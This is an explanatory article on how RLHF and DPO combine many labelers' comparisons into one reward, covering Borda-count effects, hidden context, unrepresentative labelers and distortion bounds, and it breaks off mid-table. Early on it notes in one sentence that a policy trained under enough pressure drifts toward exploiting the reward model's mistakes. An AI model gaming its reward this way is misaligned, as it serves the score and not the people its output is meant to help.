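# How self-interested and differing human labelers distort the reward learned in RLHF

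## How many people's judgments become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People called labelers (many papers say annotators or raters) compare pairs of responses and report which one they prefer. A second model learns from those reports to give any response a score, called the reward, and the language model then learns to write responses that score highly.

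A large project needs many labelers, and they do not all want the same thing from a model. Some read more carefully than others, and a few may have reasons to misreport their judgments. The standard method still combines all their judgments into a single numerical reward for each response.

### From prompts to a trained policy

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that the resulting model tends to reproduce what its training text contained, including harmful and biased passages. Developers usually then fine-tune it on good answers written by people, but these answers are expensive, and qualities like tone or politeness have no single correct example to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), says developers moved to comparisons because people often find it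 much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

The developer takes a prompt, generates two responses and shows both to a labeler. Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. One model answered "Jacob Zuma" when asked who the South African president is. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The labeler preferred GPT-4's answer, and the training record consists of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

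Labelers can often also say how strongly they prefer a response. Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes scales that range from five points with a tie in the middle to eight points with no tie allowed. Almost everyone then discards the grades and trains only on which response the labeler preferred. Labelers also work from instructions, sometimes pages of them, and Lambert lists whether they follow those instructions or their own values as an open question.

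When several people judge the same pair of responses, the developer may merge their answers before training. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts from a pool of 16 compare each pair of long research reports, and kept the majority's choice. A pair that split the experts two to one looks the same in such a dataset as a pair on which they all agreed.

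The developer then trains a reward model, which is usually a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until the responses labelers preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In the standard setup, the model receives the prompt and the response but no information about the labeler, so everyone's comparisons shape the same scores, making it a pooled reward.

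The last step trains the language model itself, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy: a rule π that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability toward the high scorers. Left alone, this goes wrong. The reward model is only an estimate, and a policy under enough pressure will drift toward responses that exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, π_ref:

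$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and τ sets the price of moving. The best policy for a given reward has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

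Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model by solving this formula for the reward gap between two responses, which equals τ times the difference in how much the policy has raised each one's log-probability above the starting model's. Training can therefore adjust the language model directly until those implied gaps fit the labelers' choices. DPO uses the same labels and makes the same assumption about where they come from, so it pools people's judgments just as thoroughly.

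### Who still does the comparing

Developers now get many comparisons from other language models instead of people, because model labels are cheaper. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a strong AI model costs under a cent. Academic experiments tend to find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones. Some later work favors having people judge the hard cases and a model judge the rest.

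Leading labs still use human comparisons to train their models. Lambert reports that the top labs treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that NVIDIA combines human comparisons from the data company Scale AI with AI feedback. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card*, for a model whose knowledge runs to May 2026, says that workers on partner data platforms help improve the company's models through "preference selection". Google (2026) also lists human preference data among the data used in the later training of its Gemini models. Outsiders can't easily judge how large a share of the feedback comes from people, because companies disclose little about their practices.

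Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preferences have low noise and high bias. Noise averages out over enough comparisons and bias does not, so on this view the expensive human labels are worth cleaning up. This depends on human errors having no common direction. If labelers share a reason to slant their answers, their errors will point the same way, and buying more labels will not remove the bias.

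### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, a developer needs some assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) \;=\; \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

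Training fits the reward model by finding the scores that make the labelers' choices most probable. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding five to every score for that prompt changes none of them.

Suppose labelers compare A and B a hundred times and choose A in 80 of them. Solving the formula for the gap gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39$$

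An even split would give a gap of zero, and 99 choices out of a hundred a gap of about 4.6.

Those hundred choices could have come from one person, 80% sure that A is better, who answered the same question a hundred times. They could also have come from a hundred people who answered once each, with 80 firmly preferring A and 20 just as firmly preferring B. Or all hundred people could prefer A, but 40 of them clicked at random, so that A got 60 careful votes and about 20 random ones. The fitted gap is 1.39 in all three cases, but a developer who knew which one applied would want to act quite differently in each. If people are split 80 to 20, a fifth of them get the response they like less whenever the model produces A. If everyone prefers A but some clicked at random, nobody does, and the true gap is larger than the fitted one. Liu and colleagues point out that the formula in its usual form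 assumes a single preference mechanism behind all the labels. On that assumption, the 20 votes for B are noise around a shared opinion.

The policy step can then widen the split considerably. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B. With τ at 1, the best policy under the penalty writes A four times as often as B, which happens to match the 80–20 vote. With τ at 0.5, the odds rise to 16 to 1. At 0.1 they pass a million to one, so the policy almost never writes B, although a fifth of the crowd preferred it. Merging labels early also widens the split. If three people drawn at random from that crowd vote on each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's answer, A wins about 90% of the time and the fitted reward gap grows from 1.39 to 2.15.

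Splits like this are common. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, had three annotators independently give each item one of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Random guessing would produce full agreement only about 6% of the time, so the annotators clearly had some shared basis for their labels. Even so, the figures imply that two annotators gave the same item the same label only about 57% of the time. With four labels available, not every mismatch is a direct conflict between A and B.

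Some of the disagreement comes from individual labelers changing their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 cases, and in only 17 of the 29 cases where they had first called one response slightly better. The sample is small, but two labelers with identical tastes who were this inconsistent would often appear to disagree.

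### Utility and average welfare

To judge whether a policy has served a group well, we need to measure how much each person cares, as well as count votes. Economists call this measure utility, a number for how much a person values a response or a model's behavior as a whole. Let u_i(x, y) be the utility that person i gets from response y to prompt x. The standard justification for using utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. If a person's preferences meet a few consistency conditions (for instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then a single utility function represents them, and choosing rationally means maximizing its expected value.

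According to Lambert's lecture, essentially none of these conditions hold for labeling. Labelers' preferences change during and after the work, depend on framing, and can be circular on complex questions. A single number also has to combine honesty, tone, length and whatever else the labeler noticed. Utility is therefore a fairly strong idealization, but it is still useful because it gives a definite meaning to the claim that one policy serves a group better than another.

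The usual yardstick is average welfare, the mean over the people who count of the utility each one gets from the policy:

$$W(\pi) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_i(x,y)\,]$$

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's responses to them. Take ten people. Eight value A one point more than B, and the other two value B ten points more than A. Always answering B gives an average welfare 1.2 points higher than always answering A, even though 80% of the group would vote for A and the Bradley-Terry gap would come out at 1.39 in A's favor.

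The formula leaves two decisions implicit. The first is who counts. Labelers are seldom the people who will use the model, and whether the judgments of paid workers carry over to end users is another of Lambert's open questions. The second is how to put everyone's utilities on a common scale. The 1947 theorem cannot provide one, because it leaves the zero point and unit of each person's utility free, and doubling one person's numbers would double that person's influence on the average. Average welfare is also only one possible target. Liu and colleagues also consider subgroup-specific utilities, personalized utilities and robust aggregates, and they regard the choice of target as the central statistical problem, ahead of fitting any richer model.

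### Honest difference and self-interest

Everything so far would hold even if every labeler told the truth. The 20 people who chose B may simply like B. This is honest difference, where labelers report sincere judgments that conflict. A self-interested labeler instead gives whichever answer pays best, whether or not they believe it. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, people with identical tastes may all click at random to finish sooner. The distinction matters to developers because no payment scheme will make sincere people agree, and no method of combining answers will recover an opinion that a labeler never formed.

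Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining many people's preferences, raises both worries about RLHF labels. Label quality may fall over a long session as labelers tire, and labelers may answer strategically if they believe that certain patterns of answers lead to better outcomes for them. The chapter does not estimate how common either problem is. Depending on the labeler, a better outcome may mean any of three payoffs.

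One reason a labeler may overstate a preference is to move the finished model's behavior closer to what they want. Someone who finds long answers mildly annoying could vote against every long answer, even the ones that were better overall. A single person among thousands has little to gain this way, so the motive is more plausible for an organized group or a small expert panel. A rule for combining judgments is called strategyproof if no labeler can ever gain by misreporting their preferences.

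Another is pay net of effort. Reading two long reports closely takes much longer than choosing one at random. If nobody checks the work, a labeler paid $1 per comparison would earn $10 an hour by making ten careful comparisons and $60 by making sixty careless ones. Researchers who collect labels already plan for this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgments, about 16%, because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior, though a discarded judgment doesn't prove that a labeler was trying to save effort.

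The remaining payoff is weight in the system. A developer may count a labeler's answers more heavily, or send that person more work, when their past answers have agreed with other people's or with known correct ones. This gives the labeler a reason to look reliable. Weight is mainly useful for gaining later influence or pay, but seeking it distorts answers in a different way. A labeler seeking influence exaggerates how they differ from the crowd, while one seeking weight has reason to hide those differences and report what the majority will probably say.

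## What a pooled reward does with honest disagreement

Even when every labeler is careful and truthful, pooled training has to combine their conflicting answers into one ranking of responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from an old voting rule. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility, and collecting more labels does not remove the difference.

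### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label without reaching the reward model, such as the labeler's income.

Fix a prompt, and let u(y, z) be the utility of response y when the hidden context is z. Each comparison comes with a random z. The labeler picks the response with the higher utility and flips a coin if the two are equal. The reward model can learn only how often y wins over all the values of z:

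$$P(y \succ y') \;=\; \Pr_z[\,u(y,z) > u(y',z)\,] \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z[\,u(y,z) = u(y',z)\,]$$

When many people supply the labels, z includes the labeler's identity. It can also stand for a slip of judgment, the day of the week, or the instructions a labeler was following. The researchers tested the effect of differing instructions on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which some labelers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each kind of label and one on both together. On prompts written to trick chatbots, the model trained on helpfulness labels scored a harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, the model trained on harmlessness labels 4%, and the pooled model 25%.

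In the original dataset, the prompts revealed the objective because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behavior. A pooled model could therefore learn to apply the right standard to each prompt. To get a clean test, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite objective. Context, such as a labeler's objective or income, distorts the learned reward only to the extent that the prompt doesn't reveal it. For example, if students mention their family's income in the prompt, a reward model can learn to score financial advice differently for rich and poor students.

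### Why training produces a Borda count

The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating a candidate drawn at random from the m responses under consideration:

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y'} P(y \succ y')$$

with a response's match against itself counting as one half. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model free to give each response whatever score fits best. Under those conditions, one response gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

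Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training moves each score until no small change improves the fit. If the model predicts fewer wins for a response than labelers actually gave it, raising the score helps, and if it predicts too many, lowering the score helps. At the best fit the two totals are therefore equal for every response:

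$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}} \;=\; \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

A higher score means a higher predicted chance of winning against any given opponent, so the response with the higher score must also have more wins. This holds even if labelers disagree and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe them. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the matching condition in 1929 while working out how to rate tournament players. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proved the same result for DPO, where the Borda count determines which responses the policy boosts most relative to the starting model.

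Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a small simulation. They numbered the responses from 0 to 1 and made each one's average utility equal to its number. All labelers got the same utility from a response below 0.8. For a response at 0.8 or above, half the labelers got a utility of twice its number and the other half got zero. These responses have the highest average utility, but under the Borda formula they should tie with responses whose average utility is only about 0.35 to 0.45. The trained scores followed the Borda count closely.

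The Borda result describes an ideal case in which training can set each response's score separately. Real reward models are neural networks, where changing one score shifts others. This can break even the most basic property of a Borda ranking, that a response ranks above another if every labeler prefers it. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that this property can fail for reward models that score a response as a sum of fixed features with learned weights.

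### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and prefer answers about topics other than Pell Grants, the US federal aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need the money.

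Suppose 80% of users get a utility of 0 from grant information and 1 from other content, while the remaining 20% get 10 from grant information and 0 from other content.

| | Grant information | Other content |
|---|---|---|
| Utility to the 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to the 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Average utility | 2 | 0.8 |
| Share of comparisons won | 20% | 80% |

The grant information is worth more than twice as much on average, but the other content wins 80% of comparisons. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly therefore gives the other content a reward 1.39 higher.

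Real labelers don't always pick the response they like better, and how often they pick it partly reflects how strongly they prefer it. If each student chose by the Bradley-Terry formula applied to their own utilities, the high-income students would pick other content only 73% of the time, because their preference for it is weak. The low-income students would almost never pick it. Other content would still win, but with about 58% of comparisons instead of 80%. By average utility, the grant information should win once low-income students make up more than one in eleven users (about 9%). With noisy labelers, it gets the higher reward only when low-income students exceed about 32% of users, and with perfectly consistent labelers, only when they exceed half.

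Shirali and colleagues construct a similar case with noisy labelers, in which 90% of people slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. The response lowers the minority's utility by 10.5 and raises everyone else's by 0.5, so average utility falls by 0.6. Labelers still choose it about 56% of the time, and DPO favors it.

### When the ranking is right

A response's utility can be written as its average plus a deviation that depends on the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled training ranks responses by average utility if the deviations are independent from one response to the next and all follow the same distribution, given a mild technical condition that rules out odd cases. A response with a higher average then has the same spread of utilities as the others, shifted upward, so it wins more often against any given alternative than a lower-average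 response does.

Random slips of attention can look like this if labelers misjudge every response by about the same amount, but differences in what people want usually don't. In the college-aid example, the grant information is worth 8 more than its average to a fifth of the students and 2 less to the rest, whereas the value of the other content never differs from its average by more than 0.8. The deviations are also linked, since the students who gain most from one response gain least from the other.

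It would be natural to blame the failure on majorities that prefer the worse option. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues also found a case where the majority is right about every pair and the ranking still comes out wrong. Response A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the others. Response B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. Their average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in each pair most labelers pick the one with the higher average. But the Borda counts are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C, so B gets the top reward. Solving the matching condition shows how the fit goes astray:

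| Comparison | Labelers choosing the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 46% |
| A against C | 60% | 74% |
| B against C | 90% | 76% |

The model misses all three rates by 14 points. It does match each response's total, and B's total is the highest because nearly everyone prefers B to C. No set of scores could match the actual rates, because A beats B but beats C by less than B does. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such cases training settles on the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the observed rates, with each pair weighted by how often labelers compared it.

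A developer who kept only the majority's answer for each pair would have ranked A first here. Halpern and colleagues point out that this common shortcut replaces Borda with another voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in a majority vote. The shortcut would not help the low-income students, because the majority in that example prefers the worse option.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

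Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method of processing anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, however many comparisons it gets. Their proof uses two responses and two imaginary populations. Response A is worth 0 to everybody. In the first population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In the second, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. In both populations, half the people prefer A and half prefer B, so a method that uses only the labels must give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one.

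That proof uses labelers who always pick their favorite. Shirali and colleagues, among others, extended the impossibility result to noisy labelers, and the college-aid example illustrates why it still holds. With noisy students, other content won 58% of comparisons. It would also win 58% in a population where every student valued it 0.34 more than the grant information. Yet the grant information is better by 1.2 on average in the first population and worse by 0.34 in the second. According to Halpern and colleagues, the ambiguity disappears only if the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with the utility gap. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens at both ends, so gaps of 5 and 10 produce nearly the same choices.

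The missing information is who gave which answer. If the same student compares the same two responses many times, the developer can estimate that student's own win rate and work back to the utility gap. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeats per person this takes, assuming that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model and that utilities have an upper limit. The limit matters because a student with a gap of 10 would pick the response they like less about once in 22,000 tries, and one with a gap of 7 about once in 1,100, so no realistic number of repeats would tell them apart. Even a few repeats may be hard to get, because a platform with millions of comparisons may have very few from any one user on the same question. The method also relies on people being inconsistent in just the way the model predicts, and the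 answers of someone who always chooses the same response show only which one they prefer, not by how much.

### Why strong preferences count for less

Siththaranjan and colleagues rewrite the Borda count in a form that shows exactly where strength of preference goes missing. Let F_z(v) be the share of candidate responses that person z values below v, counting ties as half. This is the cumulative distribution of that person's utilities, and it turns a utility into a percentile. Then

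$$\mathrm{BC}(y) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,F_z(u(y,z))\,\big] \qquad\text{while}\qquad \text{average utility} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,u(y,z)\,\big]$$

Pooled training in effect converts each person's utilities into percentiles and averages them. With only two responses, each person's favorite scores 0.75 and the other scores 0.25. The low-income student's ten-point gap in utility and the high-income student's one-point gap therefore both become a difference of 0.5.

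With many candidate responses, the pooled reward keeps some information about how strongly people prefer each one, but little at the extremes. If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, a response one standard deviation above their average sits at the 84th percentile, 34 points higher than an average one. Going from two standard deviations to three adds only about 2 points, so a response that would change someone's life counts hardly more than one they like a lot.

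Pooling honest disagreement into one reward tilts the model toward compromise. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths. A third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest mildly prefer medium. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, yet medium summaries narrowly have the highest Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe the general pattern as rewarding broad acceptability over depth of support. The usual complaint is that this favors bland answers.

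There is a good case for the percentiles, though. Average utility lets a small group with extreme wishes outvote everybody else. Suppose 2% of users would each gain 100 points from a chatbot that insults some minority, and the other 98% would each lose 1. The average favors the insults by about a point. The Borda count sides with the 98%, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Percentiles also need no common scale for utility, because doubling all of one person's numbers leaves their percentiles unchanged. (Labelers can still gain under Borda by misreporting their order of preference.)

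A cap on intensity limits strong preferences regardless of the reasons behind them. It reduces the influence of both the 2% who want the insults and the 20% who need money for college. A developer who wants to treat these groups differently needs some way to judge which strong preferences deserve extra weight, and comparisons don't provide one.

### The candidates matter too

A Borda count scores a response against the other responses labelers saw, so changing the mix of candidates can change the winner. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three responses. The first response is worth 6 to one group and 3 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 9, and the third is worth 4 to both. The second has the highest average. When the third makes up 2% of the candidates, DPO ranks the second above the first. At 4%, DPO ranks the first above the second, even though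 both groups value the responses the same as before.

To see how often this could happen with real opinions, they took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much each political group valued each answer. For 306 of the questions, about 20%, changing how often each answer appeared as a candidate could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could alter the top answer. The 20% may not carry over to RLHF, because survey answers are not chatbot responses and the utilities are estimates. But language models create a version of the problem because they tend to produce many paraphrases of a few answers. Each extra paraphrase of a weak answer adds another easy win for the responses that beat it, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard Bradley-Terry training is sensitive to such near-copies.

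### Unrepresentative labelers

The college-aid example has a second, separate problem: the company asks its customers, who are richer than students in general. Suppose 40% of all students have low incomes, but only 20% of the labelers do. With a perfectly representative sample, the grant information would be worth 4 on average and the other content 0.6, but the other content would still win 60% of comparisons, down from 80%, and get the higher reward. Now suppose the company asks only high-income students, who all prefer the other content. Changing how their labels are combined would not help, because even a method that measured their utilities exactly would miss the value of the grant information to low-income students and drop it.

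A diverse pool of labelers is not necessarily representative. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes a diverse pool, which includes many kinds of people, from a representative one, whose makeup roughly tracks the population's. It also argues that representativeness matters when the labels are supposed to reflect the views of users or the public. If the labelers' job is only to extend the designers' own judgment to more examples, a pool that resembles the designers is not a flaw.

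Outsiders often cannot tell how bad the problem is because, as *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes, little is known about who labels most reward datasets. Among the public ones, HH-RLHF had 115 labelers and PRISM had 1,500, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). That paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, has 3,603 labelers from five countries, with subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

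Zhang and colleagues also found that even a representative group of people may be offered answers that don't reflect the range of their values. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked their favorite of four answers to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected three of the four answers to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all the answers leaned secular and individualistic, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. A set of four answers sampled from a model in the usual way included one with traditional values just 15% of the time, so a labeler who wanted such an answer usually couldn't choose one. Asking the model to write four answers that reflect diverse values raised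 the 15% to 60%.

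## How much average welfare pooled training can lose

In the college-aid example, pooled training ranked content worth 0.8 on average above grant information worth 2. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out how large such losses can get. It proves that some loss is unavoidable when each person supplies a single anonymous comparison. It also finds that the loss under RLHF can be far larger than this minimum, depending on which responses people compare.

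### Measuring the loss

Take one prompt with m possible responses. User i gets a utility u_i(x) between 0 and 1 from response x, and users may differ from one another in any way. When user i compares x with y, the chance of picking x is

$$P_i(x \succ y) \;=\; \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(x)-u_i(y))\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to each person separately instead of to the whole crowd. The parameter β > 0 sets how reliably people pick the response they value more. Someone comparing a response worth 1 with one worth 0 picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. The college-aid example with noisy students fits this form if we divide all the utilities by ten and set β to 10.

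The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average welfare W and the average welfare of the policy the method produces:

$$\mathrm{dist} \;=\; \sup_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}{W(\pi_{\text{method}})}$$

A distortion of 1 would mean the method always finds the best policy. A distortion of 3 means some population gets only a third of the welfare it could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, so none of this loss comes from too little data. If the developer limits how far the policy may move from the starting model, the method is compared with the best policy within that limit.

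### A close vote with a large loss

Let β be 5, and let users compare two responses, x and y:

| | 20% of users | 80% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of x | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Utility of y | 0 | 0.11 | 0.088 |
| Chance of picking their favorite | 99.3% | 63.4% | |

Response x has 2.27 times the average utility of y, but y wins 50.9% of comparisons.

This again happens because the logistic curve flattens as utility gaps grow. The minority's utility gap is about nine times as large as the majority's, but it moves their choices only 3.7 times as far from an even split (49.3 percentage points against 13.4). Weighted by group size, the minority contributes 9.9 points toward x and the majority 10.7 points toward y, so y wins. If the curve were a straight line, each group's shift from an even split would be proportional to its utility gap, and x would win comfortably.

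Such a close vote gives y a reward only 0.035 higher than x's, so the penalty for moving away from the starting model can reduce the damage. If the starting model writes x and y equally often and the penalty's weight, τ, is 0.1, the trained policy writes y 59% of the time. At a τ of 0.01 it writes y 97% of the time, and with no penalty it always writes y.

As with the college-aid students, more consistent labelers would make the problem worse. At β = 20, the majority would pick y 90% of the time, and y would win 72% of all comparisons. In classical voting theory, voters always pick their favorite, so their votes don't show how strongly they prefer it. Gölz and colleagues note that in that setting the Borda count has infinite distortion, and even the best randomized voting rules have distortion that grows with the square root of the number of options.

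### The loss no method can avoid

For any β, Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses and each user provides one comparison. At β = 5 this floor is about 2.53.

The proof constructs a population whose labels contain no information about which of the m responses is special. A minority of users values the special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the majority values the special response at 0 and every other response at a small amount h. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a formula for the minority size at which the two groups' labels cancel exactly. With β at 5 and h at 0.11, it is 21.4% of users. Each response then has a 50% chance of winning any comparison, so no amount of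 data can identify the special response, even though its average value across users is 2.47 times that of any other. As h approaches zero, so does the required minority size, and the ratio approaches 2.53.

The developer can only guess. With two responses, a guess finds the special one half the time and delivers about 70% of the best possible welfare on average. With a hundred responses, it delivers about 41%. Reaching the floor therefore requires a long list of candidate responses, which a language model certainly has.

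The restriction to one comparison per user also matters. If each user answered two questions, a method might be able to detect that the people who chose the special response over one rival also tend to choose it over others. For that case, Gölz and colleagues proved the floor only for methods that give a response a probability of at most 1/m whenever it loses a majority vote against every other response. RLHF meets this condition, so extra answers per person do not lower its floor. Other methods could do better. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences in a population, though these results assume that utilities depend linearly on known features of the responses and require some further structure.

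### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, reaches the floor exactly. It uses win rates directly instead of converting comparisons into scores. The win rate P(x ≻ y) is the chance that a randomly chosen labeler prefers x to y.

The method treats training as a game between two players. Each player picks a policy, each policy writes a response, and a random labeler chooses between the two. A player's payoff is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Nash learning looks for the policy with the best payoff against its toughest opponent:

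$$\pi_{\text{Nash}} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi,\;y\sim\pi'}\big[P(x \succ y)-P(y \succ x)\big]$$

Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee a payoff above zero. The solution guarantees a payoff of zero, so no rival policy beats it on average. For a single prompt with no limit on how far the policy can move, this is an old voting rule called maximal lotteries, which assigns each option a probability instead of picking a single winner.

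If one response beats every other in a majority vote, the policy from Nash learning always writes that response. In the earlier three-response example, it would therefore choose A, whereas Borda scoring put B first.

Sometimes there is no such winner. Suppose labelers prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 65% of the time. This can happen even if every individual has a consistent ranking. If each response gets a single score, the scores must contradict at least one of these majority preferences. The Nash policy instead produces A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time, and no other mixture beats it.

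The argument that Nash learning reaches the floor is short. Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve with straight lines. The curve's slope is steepest in the middle, at 1/4. A straight line from the middle of the curve to its value at β has a smaller slope, ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β, which is about 0.099 at β = 5. For any two policies, they show that

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\,W(\pi) - \ell\,W(\pi')\right)$$

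Let π be the Nash policy and π′ the policy with the highest average welfare. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy, so the left side is at least zero. The best policy's welfare is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's. This factor equals the floor and is roughly β/2 for large β.

A policy that reaches the floor can still choose the wrong response. With only the two responses x and y from the earlier case, the Nash policy always writes y, because y wins 50.9% of comparisons. It would also fail the low-income students, because most labelers prefer the other content.

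The theorem is also hard to apply in practice. It covers one prompt at a time and assumes the developer knows the win rate for every pair of responses. A thousand responses make about half a million pairs, so a real system has to predict most of the win rates with a model. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers approximate the solution through self-play, training a policy against opponents generated from its earlier versions. They also note that exact copies of a response don't change the result of a maximal lottery, but near-copies can.

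### RLHF and DPO without a limit on movement

With no penalty or limit, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is then at most the square of the floor. With three or more responses, the distortion is strictly worse than the floor, and for large β it is at least about β, twice what Nash learning guarantees. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF throughout their analysis.

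| β | Chance of picking a 1 over a 0 | Floor, which Nash learning reaches | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The square appears because a Borda winner only has to do well against the average candidate. The proof compares the best response with the average candidate, then the average candidate with the winner, and each comparison can lose a factor of up to 1/(4ℓ). These bounds don't show whether RLHF's true worst case in this setting is closer to β or β².

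Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6 as a plausible value, assuming people pick a response worth 0 over one worth 1 about 1% of the time. The Nash guarantee is then 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case, though a policy that meets it could still deliver as little as 43% of the achievable welfare.

### Which pairs people compare

Real training does limit how far the policy moves, and here the bounds for RLHF get much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct cases where its distortion grows exponentially with β. A version with β at 5 shows the mechanism:

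| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Win rate against c | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

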